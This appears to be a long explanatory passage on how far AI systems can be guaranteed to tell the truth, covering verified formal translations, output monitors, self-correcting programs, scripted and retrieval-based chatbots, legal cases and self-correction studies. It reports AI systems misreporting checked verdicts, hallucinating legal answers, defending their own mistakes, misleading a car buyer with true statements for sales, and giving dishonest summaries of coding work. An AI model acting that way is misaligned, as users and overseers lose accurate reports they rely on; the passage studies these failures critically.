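For the kettle, the third step would ask only whether a return on exactly the thirtieth day counts, which is easier to judge than whether a whole formula is a good translation. If the model wrongly rejects the extra case, the shop may refuse to promise a refund it owes, but it never promises one it doesn't owe. Acar and Goldweber prove that the chosen formula is safe in this sense if the model never wrongly accepts an extra case. A second search, in the opposite direction, finds what a user can safely assume from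 the rule.

The method was tested on security rules for Amazon's cloud services. In 20 cases judged by experts, every formula it chose was safe. Choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of the cases, and having a model pick the most consistent translation was unsafe in 10%. Asking the same model about each whole formula was also unsafe in 25%, and produced no formula in another 30%.

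With no failures in 20 cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Acar and Goldweber also found at least three unsafe formulas among 152 further statements, so the model sometimes accepts cases it should reject. Their proof moves the uncertainty into a series of small, specific questions, which people can inspect more easily than a complete formula.

### When a correct verdict becomes a false reply

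A user can receive a false answer even if the formula is faithful and the solver is sound. Huang and Deng show that a language model can report the opposite of a solver's verdict, even when that verdict is correct and a separate program has confirmed it. The certificate covers the formula but not the sentence that the model writes afterwards.

The errors take two forms. In one, the model restates the verdict correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, as in "Your return meets the 30-day rule, so we can't give you a refund." In the other, the model gets both the verdict and the conclusion wrong, so the reply is internally consistent.

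Huang and Deng prove that a monitor can catch every such error only if it compares the solver's verdict with the conclusion that reaches the user. A monitor that checks only whether the reply restates the verdict correctly would approve the sentence about the kettle, and one that checks only the reply's consistency would approve a reply that is wrong throughout.

A monitor that makes the full comparison has to determine which conclusion the verdict supports, so it may as well issue that conclusion itself, as Huang and Deng recommend. A short program can print "Yes, you can get a full refund" whenever the solver finds that a refund is due, whatever the language model wrote. In Huang and Deng's experiments, more careful instructions to the model made misreporting much rarer but did not eliminate it. Issuing the verdict directly eliminates misreporting, provided that the formula is faithful.

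The shop may still want a friendlier reply than a fixed sentence. But if it lets the model add "and we'll pay the money back within two days", only the sentence beside that promise has been checked. A worst-case guarantee can cover the whole reply only if every factual sentence in it comes from a checked verdict.

People can also overstate what a machine has checked. Artificial Wasteland compared its web pages with its Lean files and found 13 statements that claimed more than the files proved, although the proofs themselves were valid.

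### Correcting a program by asking it other questions

For some calculations, a program that is usually right can be turned into one that is almost certainly right about any particular question, without anyone finding or repairing its faults. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1993). Their simplest case is a linear function, which satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for all *x* and *r*. It follows that

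f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Suppose a program is meant to compute f(x) = 7*x* on the whole numbers from 0 to 99, which wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 99 + 1 is 0. It is correct for every number except 12, where it always gives a wrong answer instead of 84. Asking about 12 again doesn't help, but a user can pick a random number, say 30, and ask about 12 + 30 = 42 and 30 instead. The program answers 94 and 10, and subtracting them gives the correct answer, 84.

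This fails only if one of the two questions is itself 12, which happens when the random number is 0 or 12. The chance of success is therefore 98%. The same bound holds for any linear function of this kind and any program that is right on 99% of inputs:

1. The user wants f(x) for a particular *x* and picks *r* at random, with every value equally likely.
2. The program is wrong about f(r) with probability at most 1%.
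3. Every value of x + r is also equally likely, so the program is wrong about f(x + r) with probability at most 1%.
4. Both answers are right with probability at least 98%, and their difference is then f(x).

Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error much less likely. Each trial fails with probability at most 2%, so the chance that most trials fail is at most about one in 840 with three trials, one in 13,000 with five, and one in 37 million with eleven.

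This turns a statement about the average question into one about every question. An adversary who knows that the program fails on 12 gains nothing by asking about 12, because the program never answers that question directly. The remaining risk comes from the user's random numbers, which the adversary can't predict. The argument requires that the program's errors stay the same while the user questions it, and that the 99% refers to numbers drawn with equal probability rather than to those people usually ask about.

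Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld extended the method to other numerical problems, including multiplication of whole numbers and of matrices. To multiply *x* by *y*, for example, one can split each number at random into two parts, use the program to multiply each part of *x* by each part of *y*, and add the four products. If the arithmetic wraps around and the program is right on 99% of pairs, all four products are right with probability at least 96%.

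The method depends on an exact equation linking the answer to one question with the answers to random others. The medicine assistant that always errs when a parent asks in teaspoons is also right on more than 99% of questions, but the method can't currently correct its errors because no known equation gives one child's dose from the doses for randomly chosen children.

### Models that prove their own answers

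A different approach is to require a model to supply a proof with each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. For 212 and 159, the right answer is 53. The model must also supply two whole numbers, *u* and *v*, such that

212u + 159v = 53.

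Here, *u* = 1 and *v* = −1 work, since 212 − 159 = 53. A short program then checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 212*u* + 159*v* = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 212*u* + 159*v*, which is 53, so it can't be larger than 53. If the model answered 1 instead, no integers *u* and *v* would pass the check, because 212*u* + 159*v* is always a multiple of 53.

In the general method, the checking program can ask the model a series of questions, some of them random, before it accepts an answer. A false answer may still get through with a small probability, which further questions can reduce. This limit on the probability holds for every input and every model, including one designed to deceive the checker.

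How often the model can prove its answer is still an average. Amit and colleagues train models either on examples of successful proofs or by rewarding them when the checker accepts. The checker will reject a poorly trained model's proofs more often. If the system abstains whenever that happens, poor training makes it answer fewer questions but doesn't make it state more falsehoods. This is much better than using a learned model as the filter, because training that filter poorly can let more false answers through.

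By 2026, models were doing something similar with research mathematics. For the ten results announced in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also wrote a Lean certificate for each one. Lean's kernel is the checking program here, and it is far more general than a test for common divisors. Because it is so general, someone must again confirm that each formal statement matches the problem, a step that is hardly needed when every question is a pair of numbers.

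Answers can also be hard to prove even when the set of questions is narrow. A model can easily prove, by listing the trains, that a timetable contains a route from one town to another with at most five changes. To prove that there is no such route, it has to rule out every combination of trains. A checker can do that itself for a small railway, but for some problems nobody knows a short proof of the negative answer. On those problems, a system that states only what it can prove would say yes when it finds a solution and otherwise abstain, even if most of the true answers were no.

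A checker can't prove from the question alone that a child should take 5 ml of a medicine rather than 50 ml. It needs figures from a medical source, and even then it can confirm only that the answer agrees with those figures.

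## Restricting answers to approved texts and sources

A pharmacy can avoid using generated text. Its pharmacists write 500 answers, and a program responds to each message by displaying one of them or telling the customer to ask a pharmacist. Customers can type anything, including any of the parent's 10¹⁵ questions about medicines counted earlier, but the program can display only 501 texts. If two pharmacists each spend ten minutes checking every answer, all 500 take about 167 hours of work.

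An engineer can easily prove that the program never displays unapproved text, whatever a hostile user types. This guarantee is stronger than domain certification because the probability of displaying such text is exactly zero.

However, the pharmacists checked each text in isolation, and customers read it as a reply to their question. "Keep it in the fridge" is true of one antibiotic and false of another, so the program states a falsehood if it picks that text for the wrong medicine. The pharmacists can prevent this by naming the medicine in the text, since "Keep opened bottles of Medicine A in the fridge" is true whatever the customer asked. If every text is true in isolation, the system is worst-case truthful, and a wrong match makes a reply useless rather than false.

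A true text can still mislead. Suppose a customer writes that she has taken eight tablets today and asks how often she can take them. The program replies, "Adults can take two tablets of Medicine A every six hours." She may conclude that she can take two more, although eight is the daily limit. The rule for truthfulness allows this reply because the text is true. To guarantee that nobody is misled, the pharmacy would have to show that the program picks a suitable text for every possible message, so the guarantee would again have to cover a vast range of conversations.

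Texts also go out of date. Suppose each of the 500 texts has a 2% chance of becoming false within a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are still true is about 43% after a month and about one in 24,000 after a year. The pharmacy can record which leaflet each answer depends on and have the program withdraw the answer when the leaflet changes, but this works only if somebody notices the change in time.

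### A chatbot that followed a script

Woebot, a mental health app, worked much like the pharmacy's program. It launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), and led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. Its maker, Woebot Health, says that its own writers wrote all the lines and its clinicians reviewed them. A large decision tree determined which line came next, using classifiers trained to interpret what users typed. CBS News reported that the writers revised their questions and answers in weekly meetings.

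This design ensured that a clinician had seen every sentence Woebot gave a user, but not that each sentence suited the conversation. The BBC's *Child advice chatbots fail to spot sexual abuse* describes 2018 tests in which a reporter posed as a 12-year-old victim of sexual abuse. Woebot replied that the message showed "how much you care about connection" and called this "really kind of beautiful". A clinician could reasonably have approved that line for an adult upset about an argument with a friend.

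In another test, the reporter wrote that smoking drugs is illegal, and Woebot suggested rewriting the thought to remove "distortions". When the reporter replied that it might be illegal but was perhaps OK, Woebot answered, "Nice job!" That reply is neither true nor false on its own, so checking it in advance could not have revealed the problem.

Woebot's makers updated the software to account for the phrases the BBC had used and added a check that users were adults. Neither change shows that the app would recognise other descriptions of abuse.

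*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) reports a later trial that measured how often Woebot understood its users. The trial randomly assigned 160 adults to either a scripted version or one in which a language model wrote some of the replies. Both versions summarised the user's problem and asked whether the summary was right. Users confirmed it in 178 of 258 cases (69%) with the scripted version and in 286 of 292 (98%) with the generative one. But average satisfaction after two weeks was about the same in both groups.

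The researchers also read all 2,207 generated replies. None gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. The rate of such failures among similar users is probably below about 0.14%, by the 3/n rule. But the reviewers did not check whether every statement was true, and they considered some replies undesirable. For example, when a user reported feeling "hungover", the app replied that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". A clinician reviewing that line beforehand would probably have removed it.

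Woebot Health retired the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025). The FDA had also not explained how companies should test products based on language models, which made the app harder to modernise. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, see the closure partly as a sign that people prefer more adaptable systems. Wysa, another app that began with scripted answers, now includes generative AI.

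*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* notes that scripted systems often misread unusual or ambiguous messages, and that the quality of their answers depends on the texts behind them. A writer for Scientific American found that such bots can't go completely off course but feel "prescriptive and flat" to talk to.

Generative AI can still fail to recognise what a user needs. In Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), testers found that apps of this kind missed warning signs, and they rated Wysa an unacceptable risk for teenagers. Two apps that schools provide had similar failures but received much better ratings because staff could step in. In simulated crises, a person called the test user's guardian within 15 minutes. Similarly, the pharmacy's "ask a pharmacist" is useful only if a pharmacist is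 available.

### Letting a model write from selected documents

Most newer systems don't limit themselves to finished answers. They use retrieval-augmented generation, usually called retrieval or RAG, in which a language model writes a new answer from approved documents:

1. The developers collect the documents and make them searchable.
2. When a user asks a question, a search program selects the passages that seem most relevant, often by comparing their meaning as well as their words.
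3. The language model receives the question and the selected passages, and writes an answer.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare retrieval to an open-book exam. A model asked for the year of an obscure court case can read it in a retrieved document. Without retrieval, it has to rely on what it learned in training and may invent a plausible year. Retrieval also lets developers correct an answer by replacing a document, without retraining the model.

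This greatly increases the number of questions a system can answer, but it loses the pharmacy's guarantee because the developers have approved the documents but not the sentences the model writes. The model also retains what it learned in training, and nothing in the method forces it to use only the passages. Magesh and colleagues warn that if a special rule conflicts with a more common one, the model may follow the common rule because that rule appeared more often in training. A company that says its assistant "answers only from our documents" is therefore usually describing what the model receives, not a proven limit on what it writes.

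The search can fail too. If it finds the right passage for 95% of questions, and the model reports that passage accurately 95% of the time, only about 90% of questions get an accurate answer based on the right passage. The system could abstain on the rest only if it recognised the failure. Statistical filtering can remove doubtful claims afterwards, but its guarantee holds only on average across questions.

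### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if its source supports it, and true if it matches the world. The table gives four possible replies to someone who asks when a swimming pool opens. The pool's leaflet says 7 a.m. on both Saturday and Sunday, but the pool now opens at 8 a.m. on Saturday.

| Reply | Faithful to the leaflet? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "It opens at 7 on Sunday." | Yes | Yes |
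| "It opens at 7 on Saturday." | Yes | No |
| "It opens at 8 on Saturday." | No | Yes |
| "It opens at 9 on Saturday." | No | No |

Magesh and colleagues found a legal example of an answer that was faithful to its source but false. In 2022, the US Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, so the test that *Casey* had set for laws restricting abortion no longer applied. Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, later gave that test as current law. It cited a real case that described the test and had not itself been overturned.

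They also give a made-up example of an answer that is true but unfaithful. It correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about the rights of suspects during police questioning and doesn't support the claim.

Faithfulness is easier to check than truth because the checker needs only the answer and the source. To conclude that a faithful answer is true, developers must also assume that the source is true and that it applies to the question. The second assumption is easy to overlook. For example, a correct medicine leaflet for adults may give a dose that is dangerous for a child.

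Developers can guarantee some kinds of faithfulness for every input. If an assistant may only quote, an ordinary text search can confirm that each quotation appears word for word in an approved document. An assistant can also include the source in its claim, as in "The March leaflet lists the pool's opening time as 7". That sentence is true even if the leaflet is wrong, but someone who relies on it will still have the wrong opening time.

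An assistant can quote a source exactly and still misunderstand it. In one error that Magesh and colleagues found, a tool reported that a court had declared a law unconstitutional, when the court had in fact rejected the defendant's argument that it was. An exact quotation of that argument would pass the text search, but a reader could easily mistake it for the court's decision.

### A test of legal research tools

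The same study tested three tools that retrieve text from large collections of legal documents: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, so that they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty questions were about general legal research, 70 about particular places or recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

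The team ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused, gave an irrelevant reply, or gave correct information without a source. On a sample of 48 answers, a separate grader agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

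| Tool | Documents searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, laws and legal guides | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, laws and regulations | 41% | 25% | About 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Articles by the company's own lawyers | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents. But Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy. Westlaw's high hallucination rate may partly reflect the length of its answers, since longer answers contain more claims that could be false. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

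Ask Practical Law AI had the narrowest set of sources and left the most questions without a complete answer, but the complete answers it did give were still unreliable. By the figures in the table, about half of them were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. A system with few sources needs to detect when they don't contain the answer.

In a statement reproduced by Price (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, which was not its intended purpose. The criticism of the comparison is fair, and the team later tested Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which the company recommended for such work. The mismatch explains why Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a complete answer, but it doesn't excuse the false answers, because a tool that stayed within its scope would have declined those questions too.

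Many of the errors were subtler than an invented case. The Westlaw tool sometimes gave the opposite of a court's decision. It also described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which a state court cannot do. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it gave a real case decided by another judge. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer who looks up the case will find that it exists.

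The companies had advertised much better results. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which means only that the linked documents exist, a much weaker property than a worst-case guarantee that the answers are true. Magesh and colleagues accept that the links led to real documents, but point out that a tool could keep this promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, in reply to every question.

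LexisNexis later said it was promising real citations rather than perfection. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found fewer hallucinations. LLRX also quotes a legal technology blog's complaint that the companies relied on unpublished internal data.

The rates describe products from early 2024. LexisNexis has since released Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. The newer products still need checking. In *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. A text search of the cited cases could have caught the false quotations, but not the misleading arguments.

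A single brief can't show how often such errors occur. In the *HalluHard* tests described earlier, even the best of the newer systems often made false or unsupported claims. That system searched the open web rather than a legal library, so the result can't be compared directly with the 2024 rates, but it shows that access to sources had not eliminated such errors.

### An airline and a city

Companies and public bodies usually have a clearer set of approved sources than lawyers do, since they write their own policies, but their chatbots can still contradict those policies. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a man who was booking flights after his grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled.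 The reply linked to a page on the same website that said the airline didn't give bereavement refunds after travel.

Air Canada refused the refund and suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal instead found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

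The airline didn't explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the false answer could have been an old script or a new sentence written by a model. Either way, the correct policy was on a page one click away, and a chatbot that displayed that page's paragraph on refunds would have answered correctly. For a more personal reply, the airline could have had a solver check the answer against its rules.

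In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that used information from the city's web pages to help business owners. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. Looking for mistakes in this way doesn't measure the average error rate, but a single false answer is enough to disprove worst-case truthfulness. The questions were also on topic, so a filter for off-topic questions would not have prevented these answers.

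### A legal duty to tell the truth

The Canadian tribunal acted after a customer lost money. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, want the law to also cover harms that are harder to trace to one victim. They use the term "careless speech" for confident, plausible answers that contain small errors, misleading references, oversimplifications or bias. One such answer may do little damage, but they fear that millions will gradually degrade what people know.

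They found little in EU law that would prevent this. Existing duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular sectors, professions or public bodies. Defamation law covers damage to reputation, and the product liability rules under discussion in 2024 mainly covered harms such as injury and property damage. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, but users can't tell from this whether its answers are true.

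Restricting a system's purpose makes existing duties easier to apply. An AI teaching assistant could come under the rules for education, and a program that writes advertisements under those for advertising. None of these rules clearly fits a general-purpose model, because it is used for many purposes. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the closest comparison may be with archives and libraries, which have duties to keep accurate records and which people use to look up facts.

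Wachter and colleagues find another possible basis in a 2013 German case. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested the words "fraud" and "Scientology", although he had no connection with either. The suggestions reflected what other users had searched for, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that people would still expect them to mean something, and that Google was responsible for them. The researchers think courts could reason similarly about language models.

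That ruling required Google to act only after someone told it about a violation, and then to prevent similar ones. Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance, so the ruling falls far short of requiring a worst-case guarantee. The case also concerned damage to a person's reputation, which most careless speech doesn't cause.

Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new duty to minimise careless speech. They would apply it to providers of both narrow and general-purpose models, because they think a narrow duty would miss the slow damage to shared knowledge. Providers would have to make their models' answers more factual, draw on a diverse and representative range of sources, and report publicly on how they do this. On contentious topics, providers would also have to consult the people affected.

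One objection to a legal duty of truth is that someone would have to decide what is true, and many people would not trust a government or an AI company to do that. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body should have this power. Their duty governs how a provider investigates and justifies claims, and doesn't impose an official list of truths. This largely answers the objection, but it also weakens what the duty guarantees. A provider could consult widely, publish its methods and use excellent sources, and a parent who asked its model about a dose could still get a wrong answer.

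The objection is also much weaker for some systems than for others. Nobody needs a ministry of truth to establish when a library opens or whether an airline gives refunds after travel, because the organisation itself sets the answer. A court can hold the organisation to that answer, as the Canadian tribunal did. A rule requiring a range of sources makes more sense for disputed questions, such as the effect of minimum wages. It would work badly for the pharmacy, whose assistant is reliable largely because each answer comes from one approved text.

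## What a system without a fixed topic can still promise

Many people want a single assistant they can ask about anything, but nobody can write an exact specification for everything such a system might state, or approve every sentence in advance. Evans and colleagues expected systems built like those of 2021 to behave erratically on at least some inputs, so they suggested the weaker demand mentioned earlier, which allows a system to make mistakes but never to lie to conceal them.

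### Never defending a mistake

Suppose a father asks how many teaspoons of a syrup to give a child who weighs 10 kg. The right answer is one, but the assistant says ten. This breaks the strict rule of truthfulness, and the weaker property concerns what the assistant does next. If the father then asks for the largest safe dose, the assistant must give its best answer, even if that shows ten teaspoons is far too much, and must not invent a higher limit to make its first answer look right.

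Whether a system is lying to conceal a mistake depends on what it believes, which researchers can't yet establish reliably. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest versions of the guarantee that evaluators could test by observing the system's behavior. These could require the system to change its mind when it sees contradictory evidence, or to state few negligent falsehoods when answering related questions.

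The first version is too easy to satisfy if any challenge counts as evidence. A system that withdraws its answer whenever a user objects never defends a mistake, but it also abandons correct answers, as many models do under pushback. The property is worth having only if the system changes its answer in response to evidence rather than mere insistence.

### Truthfulness amplification

Evans and colleagues use the term "truthfulness amplification" for asking follow-up questions to check an earlier answer. The father might proceed like this:

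1. He asks how much of the active ingredient is in a teaspoon of the syrup, and the assistant says 100 mg.
2. He asks for the largest safe single dose for a child of 10 kg, and the assistant again says 100 mg.
3. He asks how much of the ingredient is in ten teaspoons, and the assistant says 1,000 mg.
4. He asks whether this agrees with its first answer. A system with the weaker property says that it doesn't, and corrects the dose to one teaspoon.

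A system that defends its mistakes might claim at the second step that the limit is 1,000 mg, or claim at the fourth step that it applies only to tablets.

Like combined safeguards, follow-up questions help most if they fail independently. If the assistant has learned the wrong limit for this medicine, its answer to every question that depends on the limit will seem to confirm the overdose. Users can also ask how trustworthy an answer is, for example whether it would pass a stricter standard than usual.

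Follow-up questions can also reveal that a system has misled a user without saying anything clearly false. Evans and colleagues suggest asking the system whether the user would change their mind after researching the topic for a day. The user could also ask whether a particular firm of auditors would consider the last three minutes of the conversation misleading. If the auditors have published many earlier verdicts, that question can have a clear answer even when the original topic is disputed. A system's answers about itself, such as whether it chose a statement to persuade the user, are harder to check.

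The procedure works only if the system can and will answer a wide range of questions and users distrust any system that refuses. A pharmacy program limited to 500 approved texts could not go through the father's four steps unless the pharmacists had prepared for them. This kind of checking therefore depends on the same breadth that makes worst-case truthfulness so hard to guarantee.

### Whether the weaker property is easier to check

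The number of possible dialogues is no smaller, because the property has to hold after every mistake the system could make, on any topic, and for every series of questions that could follow. Evans and colleagues suggest training a second network to ask the questions automatically, so that testing would take much less effort. But the second network would still try only some of the possible questions.

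Testing also takes more work as the system improves, because testers need mistakes to ask about. By the 3/n rule, they must ask about roughly 3,000 mistakes and see the system defend none of them to be 95% confident that it defends fewer than one in 1,000. If the system makes one mistake in 10,000 answers, they have to collect about 30 million answers and identify the false ones. They could instead write false answers into the dialogue as if the system had given them, but it might treat those differently from its own mistakes.

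Some violations are easier to detect because a program can find them without judging what is true. For example, it can notice that a dose of 1,000 mg exceeds a limit of 100 mg without knowing whether either figure is right. But this only tests consistency, so an assistant that is wrong about both the dose and the limit would pass if the two figures were consistent.

### Truthful, credible and misleading

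Evaluators can only check a system's statements against what they know or can find out. A system that rarely states anything they recognise as egregiously untrue is credible, but not necessarily truthful. Training a system to pass the evaluation therefore trains it to be credible. The distinction makes little difference on most questions about chemistry or train times, but if nearly everyone shares a false belief, a system that repeats it will pass and one that contradicts it may fail.

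Evans and colleagues partly answer this by allowing a system to contradict a consensus as long as it expresses suitable doubt, perhaps adding that most experts disagree. This lets the system state unpopular truths, but even with very good evidence it would have to sound less sure than it should.

A system can also mislead people using only true statements. Suppose an assistant that sells used cars knows that a buyer wrongly assumes every service includes a brake check. It tells her, truthfully, that the garage serviced the car last week. She concludes that the brakes are fine, although nobody has checked them. If the assistant is rewarded for sales, a ban on false statements doesn't remove its incentive to mislead her, and it may learn to make more remarks like this one. She may also be less suspicious of them if she has heard that the assistant never lies.

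The buyer could ask whether anyone has checked the brakes, but only if she realises it matters. A system with detailed information about her could predict which questions she won't ask, but without any information about her it can't anticipate which true statements she will misunderstand. Before release, experts could ask many of the important questions on behalf of all users, but they couldn't foresee every buyer's assumptions.

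Severe penalties could make up for some missed questions. If a lie earns a company £500 and one buyer in 100 exposes it, a penalty of more than £50,000 makes lying unprofitable on average. Such a penalty helps when the company makes a false statement, such as a false answer about the brakes, but not when the buyer never asks.

In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online discussion held after the paper appeared, a participant asked how the authors weighed the risks of greater trust in AI. According to one reply, the danger was real, but there was reason to be sceptical of leaving a problem unsolved in case people became complacent, and the burden of proof lay with those who would do so. According to another, it was doubtful that people would otherwise learn to distrust AI, since a witty or expert-sounding style can win trust without accuracy.

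These replies are more convincing for accidental errors than for the car seller, which would still have an incentive to mislead. A promise from such a system never to defend a mistake mainly helps buyers who already suspect something.

### Whether current models admit mistakes

Language models can often recognise a mistake without withdrawing it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked three models with seven to eight billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. If a model named Hillary Clinton, they asked it separately where she was born. They kept only the wrong answers that conflicted with the model's replies to these follow-up questions. They then put each wrong answer back after the original question and let the model continue.

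The models withdrew between 11% and 26% of these wrong answers. On a second set of questions, which asked for the famous child of a less famous parent, they withdrew between 1.5% and 15%. Depending on the model and the questions, between 77% and 99% of the answers they withdrew were wrong.

This is good evidence that users shouldn't wait for a model to correct itself. It is weaker evidence that follow-up questions work, because Yang and Jia selected mistakes that separate questions had already exposed and left out those that the model's other answers supported. They also excluded models that reason at length before answering, which withdraw statements much more often.

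Whether a model corrects an error also depends on whose error it appears to be. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the errors came from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Making the model continue with a word that signals a correction, such as "Wait", reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but usually didn't start. A follow-up question might have a similar effect, although it differs from inserting a word into the model's answer.

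*Cross-Context Review* (2026) concludes from earlier research that models are unreliable at checking their work in the same conversation, and can turn right answers into wrong ones. It recommends a separate session for the review. The father would therefore open a new conversation and ask about the largest safe dose without mentioning the ten teaspoons. The assistant also couldn't tailor a lie to protect its first answer, because it couldn't see that answer in the new conversation.

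The way a prompt presents a falsehood can determine whether a model corrects it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small model, on 25 facts. For each fact, it presented a falsehood in five ways, always with the same question and the same invitation to correct it. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly. It made three errors on the 25 prompts with a framing labelled "false premise", while the reported comparison implies 18 errors on the same facts when the prompt presupposed the falsehood. The model answered all 20 control questions with true premises correctly.

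A father who asks "Since ten teaspoons is safe, when should I give the next dose?" may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks whether ten teaspoons is safe. Evaluators who test only the direct question would overestimate how readily the assistant corrects itself. The numbers come from one small model, but any test of self-correction has to vary how people phrase their follow-up questions.

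Developers of the largest models report mixed progress on related kinds of honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, says the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has finished a task, but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeys a developer's instruction to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. It also declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

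Rates of dishonesty can differ greatly between models. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an earlier Anthropic system card reported that the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a great improvement, but it doesn't guarantee honesty on every input. The figures also cover only reports on completed work, and a model that reports its work honestly might still defend a wrong dose.

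### One broad system from many narrow ones

Developers could also try to build a broad assistant from narrow systems that each have a strong guarantee. A program called a router would send each question to the system for its subject. In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed a similar approach, "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems together provide the abilities people expect from one general agent.

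In *AMA on Truthful AI*, someone asked whether it was better to align one big AI or 100 small ones, meaning to make them pursue the goals people intend. A *Truthful AI* co-author replied that aligning the 100 small ones would be easier, because a solution for one would quite possibly work for the others, but that aligning the big one would be a greater victory. The reply does not cover the router, which can undo most of the benefit of the small systems.

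Suppose each narrow system gives one false answer per million questions on its own subject. The table shows what happens if the router sends 1% of questions to the wrong system.

| Questions sent to the wrong system | What that system does with them | False answers per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 1 |
| 1% | Answers all of them, half falsely | About 5,000 |
| 1% | Refuses 99%, and answers half of the rest falsely | About 51 |
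| 1% | Refuses all of them | About 1 |

In the second row, the combined system gives about 5,000 times as many false answers as its parts would on their own subjects. Making the parts more reliable would hardly help, because misdirected questions cause almost all of the errors. To add only one false answer, the router would have to misdirect no more than two questions in a million. Even then, a user who found a wording that the router misdirects could use it every time.

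The last row suggests a better design. If every narrow system refuses all questions outside its scope, a mistake by the router can cause an unnecessary refusal but not a false answer. The combined system is then sound even without any guarantee about the router, as long as the router passes on the user's questions unchanged. However, each system needs an exact test of its own scope, and such tests are available mainly where the format of the question defines the scope.

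Anthropic has used a similar router for safety rather than truthfulness. Claude Fable 5 passed some requests on sensitive subjects to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a switching rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. A router's average behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how it handles a particular kind of question. Professional testers also couldn't easily tell which model had answered them, and a user in that position wouldn't know which model's guarantee applied.

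Anthropic says the filters in the later Fable 5.1 still block some harmless requests because it chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. A router for truthfulness would need a similar margin, so it would refuse or redirect many questions that its narrow systems could have answered correctly.

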